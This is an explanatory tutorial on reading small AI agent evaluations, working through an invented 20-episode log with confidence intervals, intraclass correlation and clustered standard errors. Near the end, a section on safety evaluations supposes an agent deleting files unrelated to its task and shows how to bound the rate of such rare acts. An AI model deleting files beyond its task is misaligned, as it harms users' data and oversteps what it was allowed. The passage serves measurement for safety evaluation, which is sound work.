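# How to read a small evaluation of an AI agent: few episodes, one training run

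## What the evaluation log contains and which question it can answer

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that works towards a goal by repeatedly acting and observing the result. Researchers evaluate agents by having them attempt tasks and recording what happens. Some evaluations include tens of thousands of attempts, but in many, researchers record only a few dozen attempts by one trained model and report the result as a percentage. That percentage can be informative, but how informative depends on what the reader wants to learn from it.

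A *task* is a problem with a way to check whether the agent has solved it, such as repairing a fault in a program so that its tests pass. An *episode* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the start until it finishes or is cut off. The agent under evaluation is a *checkpoint*, a saved model whose parameters stay fixed during the evaluation. A *training run* is one complete execution of a training procedure, called the *method*, and produces a checkpoint. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the practice tasks, so each run of the same method yields a somewhat different checkpoint. A number called the *training seed* fixes those choices. An *evaluation pass* runs every episode in the evaluation once.

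### Inside a log

Most readers see only a table of averages taken from the log. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe two reported scores for the language model LLaMA 65B on the same test, 63.7 and 48.8. The gap came from differences in the evaluation software, which nobody could have learned from the scores alone. They argue that finding out why two results differ often requires the record of each attempt.

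Evaluation software can keep such records automatically. Inspect, the framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), writes a log file for every evaluation. UK AISI's *Log Files* lists the contents: the task and the model, the settings, token usage, the aggregate results, and the input, output, target and score for every attempt. In Inspect, a "task" is a whole evaluation, a "sample" is a single problem, and an "epoch" is one pass through the set of problems. Two fields are worth checking before calculating anything. The status field shows whether the evaluation finished, since Inspect writes a log even when an error or a user stops the evaluation early. Each score also has a history of later corrections that shows who changed it and why.

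An agent's log should also show how each episode ended. The usual conventions for this come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent acts on an *environment*, which may be a game, a simulated robot or a computer with files and tools. In Gymnasium, a standard software library for such environments, a "reset" command starts an episode by putting the environment into a starting state, and a "step" command carries out one action. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of ending. *Termination* depends on the state the agent has reached, typically success or failure at the task. *Truncation* means that the agent could have continued but ran out of allowed steps.

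Evaluators of language-model agents set limits in other units too. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes caps on clock time, messages, model calls, money and tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Inspect still scores an episode that hits a cap, nearly always as incorrect. A success rate therefore doesn't separate episodes with a wrong answer from episodes that ended while the agent was still working. Caps on clock time also count minutes spent waiting for a busy server, so Inspect offers a separate cap on working time.

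Many logs also record a reward, a number the environment gives the agent at each step. The *return* of an episode is the total of its rewards, and the *mean reward* is the average return over episodes.

### An invented example

The following log is invented and small enough to check by hand. Agent A is a checkpoint from one training run, and Agent B is the same model before that training. Both attempt the same four tasks, with the same five starting conditions per task, so each agent has 20 episodes and every episode of A can be paired with one of B. An episode ends when the agent succeeds, gives a wrong answer or reaches the limit of 50 steps. The reward is 1 for success, minus 0.01 for every step.

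| Task | A: successes | A: steps in successful episodes | A: failures | B: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 8, 9, 11, 12, 14 | none | 4 of 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 15, 18, 22, 27 | one truncated at step 50 | 2 of 5 |
| 3 | 4 of 5 | 19, 24, 30, 41 | one wrong answer at step 6 | 2 of 5 |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 46 | three truncated at step 50, one wrong answer at step 10 | 1 of 5 |
| All | 14 of 20 | | four truncated, two wrong answers | 9 of 20 |

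The step counts are listed in ascending order, not in the order of the starting conditions. A success after 8 steps has a return of 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. The wrong answer at step 6 has a return of −0.06, and each truncated episode has a return of −0.50. The full log has one row per episode, with columns for the checkpoint, training run, task, starting condition, ending, number of steps and return.

### Three questions behind one score

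A's success rate is 70%. A reader could use that figure to estimate how well this checkpoint does on these four tasks, how well it would do on other tasks of the same kind, or how good the method that produced it is. Luck affects each estimate to a different degree.

Sometimes only the tasks in the evaluation matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving test with public questions and a famous open problem in mathematics, where nobody cares whether the solver would do well on similar problems. The same applies to a firm that wants to automate exactly four chores. More often the tasks represent a wider class, and the reader wants to know the agent's ability across that class.

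In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave the two quantities separate names in its *New Report*. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* is performance across the larger population of similar questions. NIST compared both for a selection of language models on a set of hard science questions. Generalized accuracy was more uncertain because its uncertainty includes the chance involved in which questions were chosen for the test. Two models may therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the uncertainty is too large to tell which has the higher generalized accuracy.

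Scores can vary by chance even when the checkpoint and the tasks stay fixed. A language model normally picks each token at random, with some tokens more likely than others, so two attempts at the same task soon diverge. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect by running several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software repairs. One agent scored anywhere from 28.8% to 32.4% with identical settings. They then set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, to zero, which in theory makes the model deterministic. The same agent's score still ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%, because of factors such as rounding in the arithmetic and the way a server groups requests. Attempts often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences grew into different strategies.

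The model is only one source of this luck. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) treats a score as the combined result of the task, the agent, the environment and the scorer. An instruction may be ambiguous, a tool may fail, and an outside service may respond slowly. Scorers can add variation too, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, an overview of this literature, mentions the considerable uncertainty when language models act as judges. In the invented log, the five starting conditions per task are also a source of luck, unless the reader cares only about those five.

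A claim about new tasks must also allow for the luck of the draw among tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supposes that the questions in a test are a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The score on one question is then

s = x + ε,

where x is the average that the model would reach on that question over endless attempts and ε is the luck of the one attempt. Both parts vary from row to row of a log, for different reasons. The supposition is a convenient fiction, since test authors rarely draw questions at random from anything. For the four invented tasks it would mean little until somebody specified what kind of task they represent.

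Wang describes a thought experiment in which ε is zero, so two models always give the same answer to the same question. Both answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is better on those questions, and repeating the test would give the same scores. But on a fresh set of 100 questions, each model's score would typically move by about 5 in either direction, so a lead of two doesn't show greater ability.

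In general both kinds of luck are present, and their variances (the variance is the average squared distance from the mean) add up:

total variance = variance between tasks + average variance within a task.

Wang calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. If agent A's observed rates of 100%, 80%, 80% and 20% were exact, a single episode would succeed 70% of the time and have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Differences between the four task rates would contribute 0.09, and luck within the tasks would contribute 0.12. Playing more episodes on the same four tasks would average away the luck within tasks but leave the 0.09 unchanged. Five episodes are far too few to determine a task's rate, so this split is an illustration, not an estimate for A.

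### Agents and the algorithm that produces them

The log records episodes played by one of the method's checkpoints, not by the method itself. For this reason, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an *agent*, a single entity that interacts with its environment, from an *algorithm*, a process that produces agents.

Patterson and colleagues compare this to a laboratory that studies how rats learn a maze. An agent corresponds to one rat, an algorithm with every setting fixed to a subspecies, and an algorithm whose settings are still open to a species. Rats of one subspecies have much in common, but any one of them may be unusually lazy or bad-tempered, so a researcher who wants to describe the subspecies observes many rats. Here, A is one rat and the method behind it is a subspecies. The comparison is a little loose, because their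 agents keep learning while the researcher measures them, whereas a checkpoint has stopped learning.

Patterson and colleagues give two reasons why agents trained with the same algorithm differ. Their neural networks often start with random parameters, and each agent gets its own stream of experience. Starting from an existing language model can remove the first source of variation. In *MLToolBench* (2026), for example, three training runs of one method started from the same checkpoint and differed only in task order and the random sampling of attempts, yet they reached three different success rates, between 46.8% and 48.8%.

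Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, make the same distinction between a *model* and a *learning approach*. They point out that a significance test on two models can support the claim that one of them would do better on further data of the same kind, but not the claim that the approach behind that model is better. To demonstrate this, they compared an approach with itself, changing only the random numbers in training, and found significant differences much more often than the 5% that the test's threshold should allow.

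If luck in the episodes can't explain A's lead over B, then this training run improved this model. Whether another run of the same method would also do so is a question about the method. The sources of chance correspond to the three questions as follows.

| Source of chance | This checkpoint on these tasks | This checkpoint on similar new tasks | The method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling by the model, environment, starts, scorer | matters | matters | matters |
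| Choice of tasks | does not matter | matters | matters, unless the claim covers only these tasks |
| Training seed | does not matter | does not matter | matters |

### Standard errors and confidence intervals

If someone repeated the whole exercise many times, luck would scatter the scores around a true value. The *standard error* is the typical distance between such a score and the true value. The standard deviation describes how far the individual results lie from their average. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, explains that the standard deviation measures the dispersion of the data, while the standard error measures the precision of the mean. More data shrinks the standard error but only makes the standard deviation more stable.

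A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. Miller uses the common 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. One of Miller's fictional models scores 65.5% on 5,000 questions with a standard error of 0.7 points, so its interval runs from about 64.1% to 66.9%. If the procedure were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. This does not mean that the true value has a 95% probability of lying between 64.1% and 66.9%. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, reports that this misreading is widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

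The imagined repetition depends on the question. For Bjarnason and colleagues, it is another evaluation pass with the same agent and tasks. For Miller, it is a new draw of questions, and for Patterson and colleagues, it is a new run of the algorithm with a new seed. The formula can be the same in all three cases, but the "true value" is different in each, so the reader needs to know what varied to interpret a plus-or-minus figure. For example, Bjarnason and colleagues report 31.4 ± 1.0% for one of their agents, and *MLToolBench* has an entry of 47.9 ± 1.0%. Neither 1.0 is a standard error; the first is a standard deviation over ten evaluation passes by one agent, and the second is a standard deviation over three training runs.

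### Which column bears on which question

In the invented log, the column that records how each episode ended gives the most direct evidence of how A does on these four tasks. It has five results per task, from which a reader can judge how much luck affects the results within a task. It also separates the four truncated episodes from the two wrong answers, which the success rate does not. The steps and return columns add detail about the same 20 episodes, such as whether a success took 8 steps or 46, but they add no new tasks or training runs. The start column lets a reader compare each episode of A with the episode of B that began in the same way.

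The task column is the one to check when estimating how A would do on similar new tasks. The 20 rows cover only four different tasks, and A's successes per task range from one to five. Episodes on the same task tend to resemble each other, so 20 rows may provide much less information than 20 separate tasks would.

The training-run column is relevant to the training method. Its entry is the same in all of A's rows and blank in B's, because B is the model before training. Getting a second entry requires another training run, since even a thousand more episodes with A would only repeat the first.

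## Putting an interval around a success rate

Agent A succeeded in 14 of the 20 episodes in the invented log, or 70%. The simplest way to judge how precise that rate is is to treat every episode as an independent attempt with the same unknown chance of success, p. The number of successes then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. The common intervals for a success rate all assume this. The log fits the assumption badly, since A solved task 1 every time and task 4 only once, and an interval that ignores such groupings can be far too narrow. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), allowing for groupings made the intervals a median of 4.1 times as wide. It still makes sense to start by assuming independence, because the corrections build on the same formulas.

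### The normal approximation

Score an episode 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p), so the success rate over n independent episodes, written p̂, has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that. According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. In about 95% of evaluations, then,

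|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

The right-hand side still contains the unknown p. The usual interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval, replaces it with the observed rate:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For agent A, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/20) = 0.102, and the interval runs from 49.9% to 90.1%.

This derivation approximates a count that can take only 21 values with a smooth bell curve, and it calculates the standard error from the observed rate instead of the true one. Both approximations are least accurate when there are few episodes or the rate is close to 0 or 1. On task 1, where A succeeded 5 times out of 5, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that A can never fail. On task 4, with 1 success in 5, the interval runs from −15% to 55%.

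Real evaluations produce such intervals too. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) examined a 20-question tool-use test in which a model must spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. The normal approximation gave some models an interval with no width and others an interval that extended beyond the range from 0 to 1. They also found both faults in the results of a 15-problem mathematics competition.

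An interval can look sensible and still have poor coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the nominal 95% interval contains a true rate of exactly 50%, where the bell curve should fit best. It does so 95.9% of the time with 20 trials, but only 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. Coverage jumps like this because the number of successes is always a whole number. A's 14 successes in 20 trials give a lower limit of 49.9%, so the interval just includes 50%. With 18 trials, the corresponding borderline result is 13 successes, which gives a lower limit above 50%, so every evaluation with that result misses the true rate.

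Textbooks often tell readers to use the normal approximation only when np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues show that such rules offer little protection against poor coverage. With 40 trials and a true rate of 50%, both quantities are 20, yet coverage is still about three points below the nominal level. The rule also depends on p, the unknown rate being estimated.

### Wilson's interval

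Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, removes the second approximation. It leaves p in the standard error and collects every candidate value of p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. Squaring the inequality above gives

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p)/n, with z = 1.96,

which is a quadratic in p. With X as the number of successes, its two solutions are the limits of the interval:

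(X + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z/(n + z²)) √(n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4).

For 14 successes in 20 episodes, the limits are 48.1% and 85.5%. A reader can check them against the definition. If the true rate were 48.1%, the standard error would be 11.2 points, and 1.96 times that is 21.9 points, the distance from 48.1% to the observed 70%. If the true rate were 85.5%, the standard error would be 7.9 points, so the upper limit is closer to 70% than the lower limit is.

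The interval is centred on 66.8%, not 70%. Anglin (2026) explains this shift in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* as the effect of adding about four imaginary observations, half successes and half failures, since z² is roughly 4. These observations move the centre a good deal with 5 episodes but hardly at all with 500. They also keep the interval from collapsing to a single point when every episode succeeds. The lower limit is then n/(n + z²), which is 57% for 5 successes in 5 episodes.

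The Agresti-Coull interval is a shortcut for calculating by hand. It adds two successes and two failures to the data and uses the normal approximation. For A, that means 16 of 24, which gives an interval of 47.8% to 85.5%.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Unlike Wilson's method, which still relies on the bell curve, the Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the success rate at which 14 or more successes in 20 would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which 14 or fewer would have the same probability. For A, these limits are 45.7% and 88.1%. Statistical software computes them as quantiles of the Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. The lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(X, n − X + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(X + 1, n − X).

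This interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, as long as the binomial model holds. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) notes that it is often considered the "gold standard" for this reason, but that most statisticians find it too cautious unless n is quite large. Because the number of successes must be a whole number, the method usually can't make the chance of error exactly 2.5% on each side, so it gives more coverage than the user requested.

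Thulin (2013) calculated in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that the Clopper-Pearson interval is, on average, wider than Wilson's by about 1/n, almost regardless of the true rate. In the log, 1/n is 5 percentage points, and A's Clopper-Pearson and Wilson intervals are 42.4 and 37.4 points wide.

Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on what "95%" should mean. Those who prefer Wilson's interval accept coverage that is about 95% on average over the possible true rates. They point out that coverage is usually worst for true rates near 0 or 1, which may not interest the reader. Thulin replies that a count of independent trials is one of the few cases in statistics where the model can be exactly right, so a real guarantee is possible. He also found that the approximate methods still fall short in larger samples. With 250 trials, the coverage of Wilson's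 interval drops to about 93% at the least favourable rate between 1% and 99%.

That argument for exactness is weaker for agents than for coin tosses, because related episodes violate the binomial model on which the guarantee depends. Wilson's interval is therefore a reasonable default for reporting a success rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval makes more sense when an overconfident limit would have serious consequences, as in a claim that something harmful is rare.

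### The Beta posterior

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values of p are plausible before the evaluation. The data then turn it into a *posterior*. The usual choice is the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures the posterior is

Beta(1 + s, 1 + f),

so A's is Beta(15, 7). The middle 95% of that distribution, called a *credible interval*, runs from 47.8% to 85.4%, almost the same as Wilson's interval.

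A posterior can also be used to calculate probabilities that a confidence interval can't provide. For example, given the uniform prior and independent episodes, the probability that A's true success rate is above one half is 96%. Bowyer and colleagues value the approach mainly because it extends to more complicated cases, such as grouped questions, for which they found no standard alternative that worked.

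The Bayesian interval's uniform prior has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the data. Thulin showed that removing this prior information gives the Clopper-Pearson limits.

### The intervals for the invented log

The following table applies the four methods to both agents and to two of A's tasks.

| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior, uniform prior |
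|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 14 of 20 | 49.9% to 90.1% | 48.1% to 85.5% | 45.7% to 88.1% | 47.8% to 85.4% |
| B, 9 of 20 | 23.2% to 66.8% | 25.8% to 65.8% | 23.1% to 68.5% | 25.7% to 66.0% |
| A on task 1, 5 of 5 | 100% to 100% | 56.6% to 100% | 47.8% to 100% | 54.1% to 99.6% |
| A on task 4, 1 of 5 | −15.1% to 55.1% | 3.6% to 62.4% | 0.5% to 71.6% | 4.3% to 64.1% |

With 20 episodes, every method gives an interval around 40 points wide for A's success rate, so the choice of method matters less than the number of episodes. The width shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes about four times as many episodes. Anglin calculated that estimating a rate near 70% takes 78 independent observations for a margin of 10 points on either side, and 320 for a margin of 5.

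The results for single tasks are even less precise. A succeeded in 5 of 5 episodes on task 1, but its true success rate there could be not far above one half. The intervals for tasks 1 and 4 overlap slightly, even though the observed rates are 100% and 20%.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Coverage is easy to measure in a simulation because the researcher chooses the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates evenly from the range 0 to 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 simulated evaluations in total. They calculated the intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how many contained the true rate. Repeating the experiment with new random numbers changed the coverage by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

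Wilson's interval and the Beta posterior came close to the stated coverage at all four sizes, and the Clopper-Pearson interval exceeded it. The normal approximation fell short. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. An interval with that coverage should need a multiplier of only 1.78 standard errors instead of 1.96. So the intervals were too short to reach 95% coverage, and they were also inefficient, because other methods achieved 92.5% coverage with less width.

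The normal approximation does badly on the smallest evaluations because they often end with no successes or no failures. In those cases it gives an interval of zero width, which misses the true rate. If all true rates are equally likely, so are all possible counts of successes. With three questions, the counts are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so half of all evaluations end with 0 or 3 successes, and coverage can't exceed 50%, whatever the confidence level. The same reasoning limits coverage to 82% for 10 questions and 94% for 30.

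The bootstrap, a popular alternative, has the same limit. It repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and recalculates the success rate each time. The middle 95% of these rates form the interval. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 such samples per evaluation, and coverage was still well below the intended level. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because if all five episodes succeeded, every new sample also contains five successes, and the interval can't reflect the possibility of failure.

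Other simulations agree on the ranking, although the size of the shortfall depends on which true rates they include. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) covers samples of 20, the size of each agent's log, and reports an average coverage of 85.1% for the normal approximation and 95.3% for Wilson's interval. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used twelve true rates between 2% and 98%, many of them near the ends of the range. With 15 results, the coverage was:

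| Method (nominal 95%) | Coverage with 15 results |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 69.1% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% |
| Wilson | 95.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.6% |

Replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution, a common remedy for small samples, raised the normal approximation's coverage to only 72.2%.

Arawjo also drew small samples from real language models' results on large benchmarks, treating the full benchmark score as the truth. With 15 results, the normal approximation did better than in the simulations, containing the true score 84.9% of the time, while Wilson's interval contained it 96.1% of the time. The results from real models are probably a better guide to a typical evaluation, and the simulated ones to an agent that nearly always succeeds or fails. Arawjo recommends Wilson's interval for success rates and strongly advises against the bootstrap with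 fewer than 100 results.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works with thousands of questions. But they point out that nobody can say in advance how many are enough in a particular case, and that the better methods are as easy to use and no worse with large samples.

### The choice of prior

The main objection to the Bayesian interval is that the analyst has to choose a prior, and the choice can change the result considerably. For the 5 of 5 on task 1, the uniform prior gives a lower limit of 54%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, is equivalent to adding half a success and half a failure instead of one of each, and gives a lower limit of 62%. Both priors are meant to express ignorance. For A's 14 of 20, their limits differ by only about a percentage point.

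Bowyer and colleagues reply that with a broad prior, the result depends almost entirely on the data. An analyst who expected a strong model could use a narrower prior and get a shorter interval, but that expectation would have to be correct, and readers might not share it.

Their main simulation is weak evidence on this point because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which guarantees that a 95% credible interval has 95% coverage on average. Their additional tests are more informative because they kept the uniform prior but drew the true rates from distributions clustered around 50%, 83% or 17%. In these tests, the credible intervals tended to be too wide with few questions, but less so as the number of questions grew. Their coverage was generally at or above that of the normal approximation.

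Those tests included few rates very close to 0 or 1, where the uniform prior can do worse. Suppose an agent succeeds 2% of the time and attempts 10 episodes. If it succeeds once, the credible interval starts at 2.3%, above the true rate. The interval contains the true rate only when the agent never succeeds, which happens 82% of the time. Wilson's interval for 1 success in 10 starts at 1.8%, and its coverage for this agent is 98%. With a few dozen episodes and a middling success rate, the objection matters little in practice. It matters more when the rate is likely to be close to 0 or 1, and an analyst can then report the interval under two different priors.

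### When something never happened

Safety evaluations often look for rare acts, such as an agent deleting files unrelated to its task. Suppose a reader checks all 20 of A's episodes and finds no such deletion. The observed rate is 0%, but an agent that did this in 5% of its episodes would still have a 36% chance of not doing it in any of 20 episodes.

The upper limit follows from the same reasoning. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no cases in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

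p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n episodes without a case, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. This approximation is called the *rule of three*, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For A, the rule gives 15% and the exact formula gives 13.9%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 episodes without a case, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

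By the same rule, after n successes without a failure, the lower limit on the success rate is about 1 − 3/n. The approximation is crude when n is very small. For 5 successes in 5 episodes, it gives 40%, whereas the exact value is 55%.

These limits are one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error lies on one side. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows only 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit for 0 of 20 is higher, at 16.8%. Readers comparing two reports should check which kind each uses. Wilson's formula is a poor choice for one-sided limits, as Thulin warns. For 0 of 20 it gives 11.9%, but an agent with a true failure rate of 12% would produce 20 clean episodes 7.8% of the time, more than the 5% the limit allows.

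*Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of when language models intervene to protect someone, shows how to report such results. It has 30 responses per condition, and many of the behaviours it tracks appeared in either none or all of them. It gives Wilson intervals of 0% to 11.4% for 0 of 30 and 88.6% to 100% for 30 of 30. The study used a single scenario, and it cautions that the intervals don't support conclusions about the models' behaviour in other scenarios.

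The same caution applies to a harmful act that never appeared. The upper limit on its rate holds only for episodes like those in the log and for acts that the reader or the scoring software would have detected. If the check detects only half of all improper deletions, the limit on their true rate doubles to about 30% by the rule of three.

### What a 95% interval does not mean

Unlike A's Wilson interval, the credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, but only for someone who accepts its prior. The two intervals are nearly the same here, so confusing them would change the numbers very little. They would differ much more if the analyst had good reason to expect a particular success rate.

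If an evaluation is repeated, the second score lands inside the first score's 95% interval only about 83% of the time, under the normal approximation. Both scores have sampling error, so the typical gap between them is √2 times the standard error, about 41% more than the typical gap between one score and the true rate. The lay summary published with *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* misreads the interval as the range into which a model's score would fall 95% of the time if someone ran the benchmark repeatedly. A repeat of A's evaluation that fell outside 48% to 85% would not be very surprising, and wouldn't by itself show that the agent or the test had changed.

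The overlap between A's and B's intervals, from 26% to 66%, also doesn't show that the two agents are equally good, because each interval doesn't account for both agents facing the same tasks from the same starting conditions.

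## How many independent observations there are

The intervals above treat A's 20 episodes as independent, but results on the same task tend to agree. After seeing A succeed in the first four episodes on task 1, a reader could predict the fifth with some confidence, so the fifth adds little information. It adds least about how A would do on new tasks, because it repeats a task A has already attempted.

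If an agent always got the same result on a given task, the 20 rows would contain four independent observations, each repeated five times. If every task had the same success rate, it wouldn't matter which task an episode belonged to, and the log would contain 20 independent observations. Most real logs fall in between.

### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, measures where a log lies between those extremes. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

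ρ = b/(b + w),

where b is the variance of the tasks' true success rates and w is the average variance of the results within a task. It is also the correlation between two episodes on the same task.

If A's observed rates were exact, w would be 0.12, as calculated earlier. But five results always lie a little closer to their own average than to the true rate. Multiplying by 5/4 corrects for this and gives a w of 0.15.

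The observed rates of 100%, 80%, 80% and 20% have a variance of 0.36/3 = 0.12. Part of that is luck, since five episodes on each of four equally hard tasks would also produce unequal rates. The within-task variance is w = 0.15, so luck contributes w/5 = 0.03, which leaves a between-task variance of b = 0.09. The correlation is therefore 0.09/(0.09 + 0.15) = 0.375.

The *design effect* is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of the average. With m episodes on every task, each episode is correlated with m − 1 others, and the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of episodes by it gives the *effective sample size*:

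n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 20/(1 + 4 × 0.375) = 8.

A's 20 episodes are about as informative about new tasks as 8 episodes on 8 different tasks would be.

Researchers have measured this correlation in larger evaluations. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* reports values from 0.30 to 0.77 for two models on GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires reasoning and tool use. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each under two prompts. The median correlation was 0.74. At that value, 20 episodes on four tasks would have an effective sample size of about 5.

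Estimates based on few attempts can be too high if the analyst doesn't subtract the variation due to chance, a step that the formula in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* omits. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two attempts per question to 0.30 with 64, as chance had less effect on the observed rates. Skipping this step would give 0.44 for A.

The paper classes a correlation of 0.75 or more as "good reliability" because the agent then behaves consistently on each task. That label reasonably describes the agent, but its score can still be imprecise. The more consistent the agent is, the less a repeated episode adds to what we know about how it would perform on tasks outside the log.

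### Three standard errors for the same 70%

With g tasks and m episodes on each, the variance of the success rate as an estimate for new tasks is

(b + w/m)/g.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives this formula. If only the tasks in the evaluation matter, b drops out of it.

For A, the formula gives a variance of (0.09 + 0.03)/4 = 0.03, so the standard error is 17.3 points. Without b, the variance is 0.15/20 = 0.0075 and the standard error is 8.7 points. Treating the episodes as independent gives a standard error of 10.2 points, which is the one used in the normal-approximation interval.

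| What the reader wants to know | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's success rate on these four tasks | 8.7 points | 1.96 | 53% to 87% |
| Neither question exactly (episodes treated as independent) | 10.2 points | 1.96 | 50% to 90% |
| A's success rate on new tasks of the same kind | 17.3 points | 3.18 | 15% to 125% |

The interval in the middle row is too wide for the first question because it counts differences between tasks as luck, although the tasks are fixed. It is too narrow for the last question because it assumes 20 independent draws. Zhou and colleagues found both errors in their data. Intervals that pooled all attempts were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set.

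When tasks have unequal numbers of episodes, a *clustered standard error* does the same job without a separate estimate of ρ. First subtract the overall success rate from each episode's score, then add up these differences within each task. If R is the total for a task, the formula is

(1/n) √(sum of R² over tasks).

For A, the totals are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −2.5. Their squares add to 9, so the standard error is √9/20 = 0.15, or 15 points. This is essentially the formula that Miller recommends, and it works well with many groups. With few groups, it gives a standard error that is too small, and the usual correction is to multiply by √(g/(g − 1)), where g is the number of groups. For four tasks that factor is 1.155, which brings the standard error back to 17.3 points.

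The adjustment can also be large in evaluations with thousands of questions. Miller calculated the standard error for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. It rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points when the calculation accounted for questions that shared a passage.

### When there are only four tasks

The multiplier of 3.18 in the table comes from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of tasks. It is larger than 1.96 because four task rates give only a rough estimate of how much tasks differ. The resulting interval runs from 15% to past 100%, and even when cut off at 100% it includes most possible success rates. We can therefore conclude very little from A's log about new tasks, though it is fairly informative about these four.

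The *cluster bootstrap* resamples whole tasks instead of single results. Its interval for A, 35% to 95%, is too narrow because every simulated set of tasks consists of copies of the same four. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of agents on multi-stage analytical work, compared the bootstrap with t intervals in a simulation. With 12 groups of related results, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true rate 91% of the time, while t intervals with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one contained it 93% to 95% of the time. With only four groups, the bootstrap has even fewer to resample.

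Even with unlimited episodes on the same four tasks, the estimate for new tasks would have a standard error of √(0.09/4), or 15 points. If the 20 episodes had covered 20 different tasks, the standard error would have been about 11 points.

Tasks can also be related to each other. If A's four tasks all involved the same program, a claim about other programs would rest on a single example. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of nesting in a test of agents that operate phone apps. Each app had several task templates, each template had several configurations with different data and starting screens, and the agent attempted each configuration repeatedly.

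They then simulated evaluations with a known true score. A bootstrap that redrew only the repeated attempts produced 95% intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Redrawing the configurations too raised this to 56%, and redrawing the task templates raised it to 95%. Because they had chosen the 15 apps deliberately, they never redrew them, so the intervals apply only to those apps.

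All these formulas for new tasks assume that tasks are drawn at random, which is convenient but untrue. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. If the evaluator picked A's tasks because they looked easy, no standard error would reflect that.

### How far repeated passes differ

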